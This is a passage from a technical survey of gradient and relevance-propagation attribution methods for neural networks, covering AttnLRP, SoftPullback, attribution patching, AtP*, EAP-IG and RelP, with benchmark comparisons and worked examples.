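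The forward pass returns the same output as before, and the rest is a standard backward pass. Arras and colleagues measured AttnLRP as 1.8 to 2 times as fast this way as with the earlier software on BERT, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a LLaMA-3 model with about a billion weights. (RelP, in a later section, uses the same trick to score the inner parts of language models, and MambaLRP uses it for a different kind of language network.)

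### AttnLRP against the gradient methods

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by the area between two deletion curves, one from each end of the ranking. They also gave the language model Mixtral questions about a passage and checked how often the highest-scored word lay in the correct answer. Higher is better throughout:

| Method | Image transformer, photographs | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top word in answer |
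|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP clearly beats both averaging methods and needs only a single backward pass. The reasons differ between images and text. On photographs, almost all the improvement comes from the gamma rule, and following relevance through the attention weights adds only 0.13. This suggests noise is the main problem with gradients in the image model. However, the gamma rule has a setting that needs careful tuning, and each trial value takes another backward pass.

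On text, AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule, so its advantage over CP-LRP comes from the attention and product rules. The gap is largest on Mixtral, which has extra softmax and gating operations. A simpler one-pass method, which multiplies each layer's attention maps by their gradients and combines the results, came fairly close on Wikipedia with a score of 9.79.

The paper doesn't compare the time or memory of AttnLRP with those of Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, but we can compare their computation by counting passes. AttnLRP takes one step plus a little arithmetic on individual numbers, so it needs about as much computation as Input×Gradient, which fits the timings by Kang and colleagues in an earlier section. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad need about that much for every step.

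Like any gradient method, AttnLRP has to store activations for the backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues suggest gradient checkpointing to reduce the memory this uses. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad can run their steps one after another and reuse the same memory, so AttnLRP uses less memory than they do only if they run those steps in parallel.

The same pass also scores every inner unit. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP gave a high score to a unit that responds to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this unit off and strongly amplified another that responds to sweets. The model then continued a similar prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This is a single example in which two units were changed at once, but it shows that the scores can identify units that affect the output.

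### BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3

Arras and colleagues tested the rules on grammar. They used about 29,000 sentences in which the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and explained the difference between the scores of the two forms. The correct explanation, they assume, highlights the verb's subject. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens:

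| Method | BERT-large | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.212 | 0.321 | 0.377 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.555 | 0.579 | 0.275 |
| LRP, attention held constant | 0.560 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.641 | 0.779 | 0.885 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.885 | 0.614 |

ALTI-Logit takes two forward passes and no backward pass. It traces how the attention layers pass each token's information towards the output, but it doesn't trace the contributions of the layers in between back to the tokens.

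Input×Gradient does poorly on all three models, and changing a few backward rules improves it greatly without adding passes. But no rule is best on every model. AttnLRP leads on LLaMA-3 but does worse on GPT-2 than the simpler version that ignores the attention weights. On the smaller BERT model, the size of the gradient does as well as AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking changes between model families, so a result on one family is weak evidence about another.

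They left out Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad because these need extra passes and have settings that a user can't tune without knowing the right answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether averaging over several passes would have done as well. It also measures localisation rather than faithfulness, since a model might use a word other than the subject to choose the right verb form.

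### Maps that are the same for every class

Some backward rules produce heat maps that barely depend on the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain why in *When Explanations Lie*. The worst case is the rule that counts only positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ((aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺) × Rⱼ

The gamma rule approaches this rule as γ grows. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix returns the same pattern for every input, and only the pattern's scale changes.

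A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. An explanation of class A starts with relevance (1, 0), and one of class B with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After five layers they are (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002), and a heat map would show no difference.

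Sixt and colleagues tested this on two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 (identical) for the affected rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. Replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers also left the affected maps almost unchanged, even though that layer decides the class.

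The problem also affected Guided Backpropagation, an older method that discards negative signals at each ReLU. In network f above, the signal for x₂ is negative, so the method always gives x₂ a score of 0, even though raising x₂ can lower the output. LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT passed the tests. When Sixt and colleagues stopped DeepLIFT's positive and negative scores from influencing each other, DeepLIFT failed too, so the negative signals seem to distinguish the classes.

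One remedy is to use the basic rule in the last layers and the positive rule only in the earlier ones. On VGG-16 this made the maps respond to the last layers, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions, and on ResNet-50 it didn't solve the problem. Another remedy subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This highlights the differences between the maps, but according to Sixt and colleagues it doesn't remove the convergence itself. They concede that the defect may be harmless in some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are enough.

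The theorem doesn't apply to AttnLRP on language models, because the rules AttnLRP uses there keep negative contributions. On image transformers, AttnLRP uses the gamma rule, which approaches the positive rule as γ increases. A user who raises γ to get a cleaner map should therefore check that the map still changes with the class.

### Leaving out one token at a time

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that AttnLRP's half-and-half rule violates implementation invariance. Its example is the product of 2, 3 and 4, with an output of 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule assigns a relevance of 12 to the 4 and splits the other 12 equally between the 2 and the 3. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24 in either case.

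You et al. confirmed the effect in small networks with a form of attention that has no softmax, where the multiplications can be done in either order. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two products and prevents this regrouping. AttnLRP's rule for a product of three factors would also give each number 8, as Integrated Gradients does. The objection is correct, but it shows more about how the scores depend on the way a programmer divides up a calculation than about the size of the error in a real model.

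Their second result comes from two real transformers, both versions of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of texts. They compared each method's scores with the change in output after leaving out one token at a time, and CP-LRP agreed with these changes better than AttnLRP did. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be better in the early ones. The researchers suspect that AttnLRP agreed less well because its softmax rule relies on the local slope, which can miss the large change that follows when a token is removed.

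But AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on insertion and deletion tests, which remove many tokens. The two results are compatible because leaving out one token at a time is an imperfect standard, as the redundant pair showed. Ancona and colleagues also found that removing single features is best for identifying the few most important ones, while Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP better capture the joint effect of many. A user who wants to know the effect of removing one word may do better with CP-LRP, at least on models like BERT.

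### Backward rules as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives several of these seemingly separate rules from a game between two players. Play starts at the output and moves backward through the network, one layer at a time. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to a unit in the layer below. Moving along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent.

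For the ordinary gradient, the weights set the probability of each move. In the linear model f = 2x₁ − x₂, the game reaches x₁ with probability ⅔ and x₂ with probability ⅓. Multiplying these probabilities by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 3, gives 2 and 1. The game reaches x₂ on the opponent's turn, so its value counts as negative, and the result is the gradient, (2, −1). In a ReLU network, the best strategy is to stop at every inactive ReLU, just as the backward pass sends no gradient through it.

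A second game lets the players choose the route but rewards them for varying their choices. At one strength of this reward, the best strategy gives exactly the αβ rule, a version of LRP that weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. The positive-only rule is the case α = 1 and β = 0.

The framework also suggests new rules. Weakening the reward for variety concentrates play on the strongest routes, and making the players avoid risk reduces the influence of units that react strongly to noise in the input. A rule of this kind located objects better on an image transformer than all the methods it was compared with, including those designed for transformers. The rule holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. Sending the full gradient through attention instead lowered the localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. Some options, such as averaging over several transformed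 copies of the image, take more than one pass.

The game partly answers the objection about maps that hardly change, because one can compare the routes that play takes through the network as well as the final heat maps. When the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the routes differed clearly even where the maps still looked alike. So the backward pass can contain information about the later layers, but a user who looks only at the heat map won't see it.

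## Softening the gates in the backward pass (soft pullbacks)

LRP and DeepLIFT change the backward rules to divide up the output, or its change from a baseline, more sensibly. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) changes them mainly to reduce noise. Its method, SoftPullback, replaces each on-off gate with a gradual one and takes a single backward pass instead of SmoothGrad's many. The paper first appeared in July 2025 and was last revised in November 2026.

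### A linear map that depends on the input

As noted for B-cos networks, a ReLU network without biases multiplies its input by a matrix W(x) that depends on which gates are open. Biases add a second term:

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

where b(x) collects the effects of the biases. In the comments on *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, a forum post about an early version of the method, a reader asked whether this means that deep networks are linear, which would be false. It doesn't, because another image opens other gates and so has another matrix.

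To explain one class, take a vector u with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other class. The pullback is

pullback = W(x)ᵀu

where W(x)ᵀ is the transpose of W(x). Since u · W(x)x = (W(x)ᵀu) · x, the pullback contains the weights that the network applies to the pixels of this particular image to compute the class score, leaving aside the biases.

In a ReLU network, the pullback is the same as the gradient. A small enough change to the image doesn't flip any gates, so W(x) and b(x) stay constant and the gradient is W(x). The same is true of max pooling.

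In a transformer, by contrast, W(x) shifts with every change in x, however small. By the product rule, the gradient is then the current weights plus a term for the effect of x on those weights. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) derives this split for each layer of an image transformer. The pullback keeps only the current weights. For example, the activation function GELU returns z × Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At z = 1 the pullback's factor is Φ(1) = 0.84, but the derivative is 1.08, because raising z also increases the gate, Φ(z). The pullback also holds the attention weights constant, as well as the mean and divisor in layer normalisation.

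These rules are nearly the same as CP-LRP's, so multiplying the plain pullback by the input gives roughly CP-LRP's scores. Unlike B-cos explanations, pullbacks work on standard pretrained networks.

### From an on-off gate to a gradual one

Since the plain pullback of a ReLU network is the gradient, it is just as noisy. SoftPullback therefore uses a different backward rule for each ReLU:

signal passed back = Φ(z/τ) × signal received

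Here z is the ReLU's input in the ordinary forward pass, and the temperature τ sets how gradual the gate is. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to z, the result is positive with probability Φ(z/τ), so Φ(z/τ) is the average of the on-off gate over the noise.

In the one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU receives −1 at x = 2. With τ = 1, the gate is Φ(−1), so the signal at x is about 0.16, while the gradient is 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 approaches the same value as the number of samples grows, but SoftPullback computes it in one pass without sampling error. SoftPullback shares SmoothGrad's weakness with saturation. At τ = 0.6, the setting in the paper's experiments, the signal is only 0.05.

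The softer gate helps more with units close to their threshold. Suppose two units respond to two parts of the same object and receive inputs of 1 and −0.1. The on-off gates are 1 and 0, so the second part disappears from the map. With τ = 0.6, the gates are 0.95 and 0.43, and both parts appear. SoftPullback also softens max pooling. If a group contains only the values 1 and 0.9, the ordinary backward pass sends the whole signal to the first, while SoftPullback uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.3 to send 58% to the first and 42% to the second.

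Soft pullbacks leave the forward pass unchanged, so the prediction stays the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, had earlier smoothed both passes by replacing ReLU with softplus, a similar function without a kink. They had found that an almost invisible change to an image could turn its heat map into one of their choosing while the output stayed nearly constant, and they wanted to protect explanations against such tampering. They proved that, for a one-layer network, the softplus gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad with noise that is close to Gaussian. The softplus gradient took one forward and one backward pass instead of SmoothGrad's usual 10 to 50, and it protected explanations about as well. For deeper networks, they observed that the two methods produce similar heat maps but did not prove the result.

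### Why the match fails in deep networks

The backward pass of a deep network multiplies many gates together. Softening each gate separately makes the same approximation as DeepLIFT's slopes. It is exact only if the gates open and close independently, and gates that depend on the same pixels generally don't.

Adding a redundant ReLU to the one-input network shows the error:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − x))

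The outer ReLU never changes its input, so the function is the same as before. Under noise the two gates open together, so SmoothGrad's limit at x = 2 is still 0.16. But in SoftPullback the outer ReLU receives 0, so its gate is Φ(0) = 0.5, which halves the signal to 0.08.

A shared temperature causes another error. Writing the function as 1 − ReLU(10(1 − x))/10 also leaves it unchanged, but noise in x is then ten times as large when it reaches the ReLU. The correct gate for σ = 1 is Φ(−10/10), which is 0.16 again. With τ = 1, SoftPullback uses Φ(−10), which is practically zero. SoftPullback therefore violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does.

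Satkiewicz and colleagues use one temperature for all the ReLUs in a network and leave separate temperatures to future work. *Playing the Network Backward* has an optional gate of the same shape that estimates the noise at each unit, using one extra pass that tracks means and variances. That pass raised the time per image on a transformer from 0.10 to 0.17 seconds. But the configuration that located objects best on that transformer did not use this gate, so it is unclear how much the gate helps.

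Soft gates also change which routes through the network count most. With on-off gates, a route through ten open ReLUs has a gate factor of 1, even if every ReLU is barely open. With soft gates, a route whose ten gates are all 0.95 has a factor of 0.60, and one whose gates are all 0.6 has a factor of 0.006. Satkiewicz and colleagues hypothesize that networks do an important part of their computation along the strongly active routes. If so, SoftPullback might explain a network better than the average it imitates.

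### Results on image classifiers

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested soft pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three pretrained networks: the convolutional classifiers ResNet50 and VGG11, and the transformer PVT. They took four gradient methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad and an iterative method described below) and replaced the gradients in each with soft pullbacks. They then compared each modified method with the original on five measures, for a total of 60 comparisons across the three networks. Soft pullbacks were better in 46 and worse in 7, and the other 7 showed no clear difference.

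These are some of the results for ResNet50. The localisation score is measured on mosaics of several photographs, and the faithfulness correlation compares the scores of image patches with the drop in the output when those patches are replaced with grey. The times are for ten images.

| Method | Seconds | Infidelity (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
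|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.064 | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.952 |
| SoftPullback | 0.097 | 5.99 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.119 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.222 | 73.2 | 0.622 | 0.201 | 0.982 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.63 | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.639 |
| SmoothGrad with soft pullbacks | 4.10 | 8.12 | 0.713 | 0.326 | 0.220 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.45 | 66.8 | 0.626 | 0.244 | 0.788 |

SoftPullback has the best score on all four measures and takes about 1.5 times as long as the gradient. Its infidelity is far lower than SmoothGrad's, so the soft gates must do more than approximate SmoothGrad, as expected from the argument about routes. On this network, averaging soft pullbacks over noisy copies took about forty times as long and made every score in the table worse.

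The fourteenfold drop in infidelity probably overstates the improvement, since the faithfulness correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.39. Satkiewicz and colleagues rescaled each map to best fit the measured changes before computing its infidelity. A map can therefore have low infidelity because it matches the average change, even if it is poor at distinguishing which patches matter most. Matching the average does not raise the correlation.

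The comparison with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT needs more caution. Infidelity requires scores per unit of input, but by default Captum's versions of these two methods return scores multiplied by the distance from the baseline. If Satkiewicz and colleagues kept the default, the infidelity figures for both methods are too high. This problem doesn't affect the plain gradient or SmoothGrad.

The times come from a laptop with 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, and they depend on more than the number of passes. GradientSHAP took 0.42 seconds on ResNet50 and 2.93 on PVT, although a plain gradient took almost the same time on both models. On ResNet50, SoftPullback was still 27 times as fast as SmoothGrad and 97 times as fast as Integrated Gradients, and no plausible correction for these other factors would reverse that order.

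SmoothGrad won on one measure, monotonicity correlation, which checks whether the output varies more when random values replace higher-scored pixels. SmoothGrad scored 0.385 to SoftPullback's 0.375 on VGG11, and 0.280 to 0.164 on PVT. Soft pullbacks lost seven comparisons in all, five of them on this measure.

The temperatures matter too. Satkiewicz and colleagues settled on 0.6 for ReLU and 0.3 for max pooling after trying out settings on smaller sets of images. Changing only the ReLU temperature gave these infidelity scores:

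| ReLU temperature | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25.5 | 38.2 |
| 0.4 | 7.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 14.6 |

Even the worst of these is well below the plain gradient's 83.3 and 100.1, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing a particular setting, though its size does. On VGG11, lowering the max-pooling temperature to 0.01 improved infidelity from 16.3 to 9.1 but worsened max-sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.56. All these results come from the method's developers, who chose the temperatures and adapted some of the measures to suit images.

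Satkiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the map depends on the class, the test that some LRP rules failed. For each photograph, they correlated the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. For SoftPullback on ResNet50, the two maps were strongly related on many photographs, either similar or nearly opposite. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the plain gradient. Their mean was only 0.06 in absolute value because positive and negative correlations cancel.

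### Five steps instead of one (PullbackAscent)

PullbackAscent applies SoftPullback repeatedly. At each step, it computes the soft pullback for a target class, rescales it to a fixed length, and adds it to the image. After five steps by default, it returns the difference between the final image and the original. The steps have to run in sequence, but most averaging methods need dozens or hundreds of passes. On ResNet50, ten images took 0.42 seconds.

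The same loop with ordinary gradients, called GradientAscent, tends to produce the adversarial noise described earlier. PullbackAscent did better than GradientAscent in 14 of 15 comparisons, and its infidelity was between 2.8 and 5.5 times lower. Whether it also improves on a single soft pullback depends on the network, as the infidelity scores show:

| Steps | ResNet50 | VGG11 | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
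| 1 | 5.96 | 15.93 | 6.22 |
| 2 | 5.47 | 9.00 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 6.80 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 5.38 | 5.62 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 5.53 | 5.09 | 1.56 |

The extra steps make little difference on ResNet50, but they reduce infidelity a lot on the other two networks. Most of that reduction comes from the second and third steps. Going from three steps to five lowered the localisation score on all three networks, so three steps may be a better choice for a heat map.

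Ten steps of PullbackAscent toward the target class "ostrich" added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich. PullbackAscent produces these shapes without a generative model, whereas diffusion counterfactuals need one to keep the image realistic. Satkiewicz and colleagues support the comparison with example pictures and attribution scores, but they don't report how often the prediction flips or how realistic the images are, which are the standard measures for counterfactuals. The loop also has no term that keeps the changes small, so the result isn't necessarily the smallest change that would flip the prediction.

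### Transformers

On PVT, soft pullbacks won 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 33 of 40 on the convolutional networks. Replacing the gradient with SoftPullback lowered infidelity from 8.9 to 6.3 and raised localisation from 0.557 to 0.617, but slightly worsened monotonicity correlation and max-sensitivity.

This test provides little evidence about soft gates. PVT uses GELU, whose gate is already Φ(z), and these experiments kept the gate temperature at 1 and did not soften attention. SoftPullback is then the same as the plain pullback, so the modest gains come from treating the attention weights, gates and normalisation as constants. Softening attention by raising its temperature to 5 gave mixed results, reducing infidelity from 6.3 to 5.9 but lowering localisation to 0.572.

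Averaging still helped on PVT, unlike on ResNet50. SmoothGrad with soft pullbacks had an infidelity of 5.0 and reduced max-sensitivity from 1.07 to 0.52. A single pass may therefore be enough for a ReLU network but not for a transformer.

DAVE, from Wróbel and colleagues, accepts the extra passes. It starts from the plain pullback but averages it over 50 copies of the image, each with a little noise and a small random rotation or other shift in position. After each backward pass it undoes the movement so that the maps line up. The movement is meant to remove a grid pattern from the maps, which arises because image transformers cut the picture into square patches. The table gives localisation scores on two transformers, in percent:

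| Method | ViT-B | DeiT III-B |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 32.7 | 30.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 |

AttnLRP comes within two points of DAVE on ViT-B with one pass instead of 50, but DAVE is clearly ahead on DeiT III-B. The comparison doesn't score DAVE on a single copy of the image, so it doesn't show how much of DAVE's lead comes from averaging. *Playing the Network Backward* similarly averaged over 50 moved copies with its own LRP rule, and for that rule the averaging was hardly worth the computation. On ViT-B, the time per image rose from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds, while localisation improved only from 0.509 to 0.520 and a deletion score worsened from 6.97 to 7.72.

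Satkiewicz and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The pullback's treatment of attention could be a bigger problem on language models, because it ignores how a word affects where the model attends. AttnLRP, which includes this effect, mostly did better on text than CP-LRP, which ignores it. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that ignoring this effect can discard crucial information.

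This method keeps the gradient's path through the softmax open, but recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature in the backward pass. When two words carry the same information, lowering one word's attention score only shifts weight to the other, so the ordinary gradient is close to zero for both, much as ablating either half of the redundant pair gave a score of zero. The higher temperature brings in words with different information, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. Together with changed rules for normalisation and products, this gave more faithful scores for input words than existing gradient methods on several language models.

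## Scoring the inner parts of language models (attribution patching)

Most of the methods so far score pixels or words. A backward pass also gives the gradient for every intermediate result, so it can score the inner parts of a network. In a language model, these parts are usually the attention heads (each attention layer has several, and each head moves its own information between words), the MLP blocks between the attention layers, and the individual neurons in those blocks. Researchers use the scores to look for circuits, which are small sub-networks that carry out a particular task.

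### One forward pass per component

Activation patching measures the effect of an inner part directly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for it. The method needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the next word should be "Mary", and a second version in which Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Let L be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". After running the model on both prompts and storing the activations, one runs it on the first prompt again with a single activation replaced by its value from the second:

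effect = L(first prompt with one activation replaced) − L(first prompt)

The second prompt serves as the baseline. It is ordinary text, so its activations are less artificial than zeros. Comparing the two prompts also cancels out whatever they share. For instance, an attention head that responds to English text has the same activation on both, so replacing one activation with the other changes nothing.

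Like ablation, activation patching gives two heads a score of zero each if either one is enough to produce the right answer. Nanda mostly patches in the opposite direction, from the first prompt into the second, where patching either head alone restores the answer. But if the answer requires both heads, patching in Nanda's direction gives each a score of zero, while patching in the original direction gives both a nonzero score.

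The bigger practical problem is computation, because every component needs its own forward pass. A model with 10,000 components takes 10,002 forward passes for one pair of prompts, including the two that store the activations, and researchers usually average over many pairs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron at each position in the text as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

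### Three passes for all components

Attribution patching estimates the same effects from a gradient. Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt and a′ its activation on the second. If L changed at a constant rate between the two, with everything else held fixed, then

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Subtracting L(a) gives the estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. Apart from its sign, the formula is Input×Gradient applied inside the network, with a′ as the baseline. One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, one backward pass on the first prompt gives every gradient, and the remaining arithmetic is negligible.

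These three passes take about as much computation as three or four forward passes, so for the model with 10,000 components, attribution patching is roughly 2,500 to 3,300 times as fast as patching each component separately. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching.

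Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then testing them more rigorously. Kramár and colleagues do this by running activation patching on the highest-scored components. Checking the top 100 of the 10,000 adds 100 forward passes, about 1% of the full search. The check exposes any component whose score is too high, but it misses important components with scores near zero because they are never selected for checking. False negatives are therefore the main concern.

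### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The estimate is most accurate when the patch makes a small change. On GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it worked well for individual heads but badly for the residual stream, the running total to which every head and MLP block adds its output. Replacing this total is a large change, and the normalisation layers that read from it respond non-linearly. The estimate was also poor for the first MLP block, which in this model acts like an extension of the word embeddings. Embeddings of different words are separate points, so the slope at one gives little information about another.

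Attention causes saturation, the same problem as in the one-input network. Suppose a head splits its attention between two words, and the first word's attention score is 8 higher than the second's. The softmax then gives the first word a weight of 0.9997. If patching lowers the difference to 0, the weight falls by about 0.5. But the softmax's slope at a difference of 8 is only 0.000335, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.0027, nearly 200 times too small.

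Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, fixes this for queries and keys, the two quantities that determine the attention weights. It computes the new weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this naively for every key would take computation proportional to the cube of the text's length, but rearranging the calculation reduces that to the square. The whole fix takes less computation than two forward passes.

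Cancellation causes a different kind of false negative. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01 and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

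AtP* addresses this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. In a 12-layer model where the whole indirect effect goes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 1. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by one less than the number of layers, so the score is 1.10/11 = 0.10. It matches the true effect exactly only by luck, but the component now ranks high enough for someone to check it.

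GradDrop adds the most computation to AtP* because it needs extra backward passes. Reusing intermediate results reduces these to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 full backward passes for a model with L layers, or about 16 for 32 layers. AtP* then takes as much computation in total as roughly 20 to 40 forward passes, several times more than plain attribution patching but far less than 10,000 forward passes.

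Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, counting how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat every gradient-free approximation of activation patching they tested, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP* improved on it further. In the example they plot, a question about which country a city is in, most of the improvement for attention came from the softmax repair. GradDrop identified a few important neurons that would otherwise have been missed, but its initial passes made it look worse in the overall comparison. It also helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the pair.

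AtP* can still miss important components even with both repairs, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical test that patches random groups of the low-scored components together. They use the results to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component that AtP* overlooked.

### Averaging over several points (EAP-IG)

A circuit consists of connections as well as components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended attribution patching to connections, or edges, still using two forward passes and one backward pass. They score an edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. They found that this did better than earlier automated methods, which relied on activation patching.

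In 2024, Hanna and colleagues combined the method with Integrated Gradients to make EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It replaces the single gradient with an average over m points on the straight line between the two prompts' inputs:

EAP-IG score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∂L/∂a at the k-th point

Averaging deals with saturated attention. In the example above, five gradients taken at evenly spaced attention scores between 8 and 0 give a fall of 0.4996, almost exactly right. The method takes m steps however many components or edges there are, so ten points take about ten times as much computation as one backward pass and its forward pass. (The integration error from using few points is the same problem as with Integrated Gradients on images.)

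However, all the components change together along this line, while activation patching changes only one. Suppose L = a₁a₂, with both activations at 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Replacing either activation alone lowers L by 1, and plain attribution patching gives exactly −1 for each. EAP-IG splits the joint effect between them, giving −½ for each. These scores add up to the total change of −1, but each is only half the effect of patching that component alone. Using more points along the line doesn't help, because −½ is the exact value of the integral.

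If a single component moves along the line while the others stay fixed, the average gradient over enough points gives that component's exact effect. This takes m forward and m backward passes, while activation patching computes the same effect with one forward pass.

Integrated Gradients can take less computation than patching when one scores every pair of components in two layers. Suppose each layer has d components, and we want to know how each connection between them affects the final output. Patching the connections one at a time takes d² forward passes. Integrated Gradients takes m steps for each of the d receiving components, because one backward pass from a receiver gives its gradient with respect to every sender. With d = 1,000 and m = 50, that is 50,000 steps instead of a million forward passes, or a tenth to a seventh of the computation. This advantage disappears if we only want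 to know how much each sender changes each receiver, because we can ablate each sender once and measure all the receivers, which takes just 1,000 forward passes.

### Replacing the gradients (RelP)

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the single backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in the attribution patching formula with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

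RelP score = (a′ − a) · ρ

RelP gets the coefficient from an ordinary backward pass that treats certain terms as constants, as described earlier for LRP. For GPT-2 and Pythia, these terms are the divisor in each normalisation layer and the gate in each activation function. For the newer Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, which have gated units, RelP also splits relevance equally between two multiplied signals. It uses no special rule for attention. The total is again two forward passes and one backward pass.

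Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary, in which they swapped the names' roles. They ran activation patching on eight models and calculated how closely each fast method's scores correlated with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In each cell below, the first number is for attribution patching and the second for RelP:

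| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
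| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

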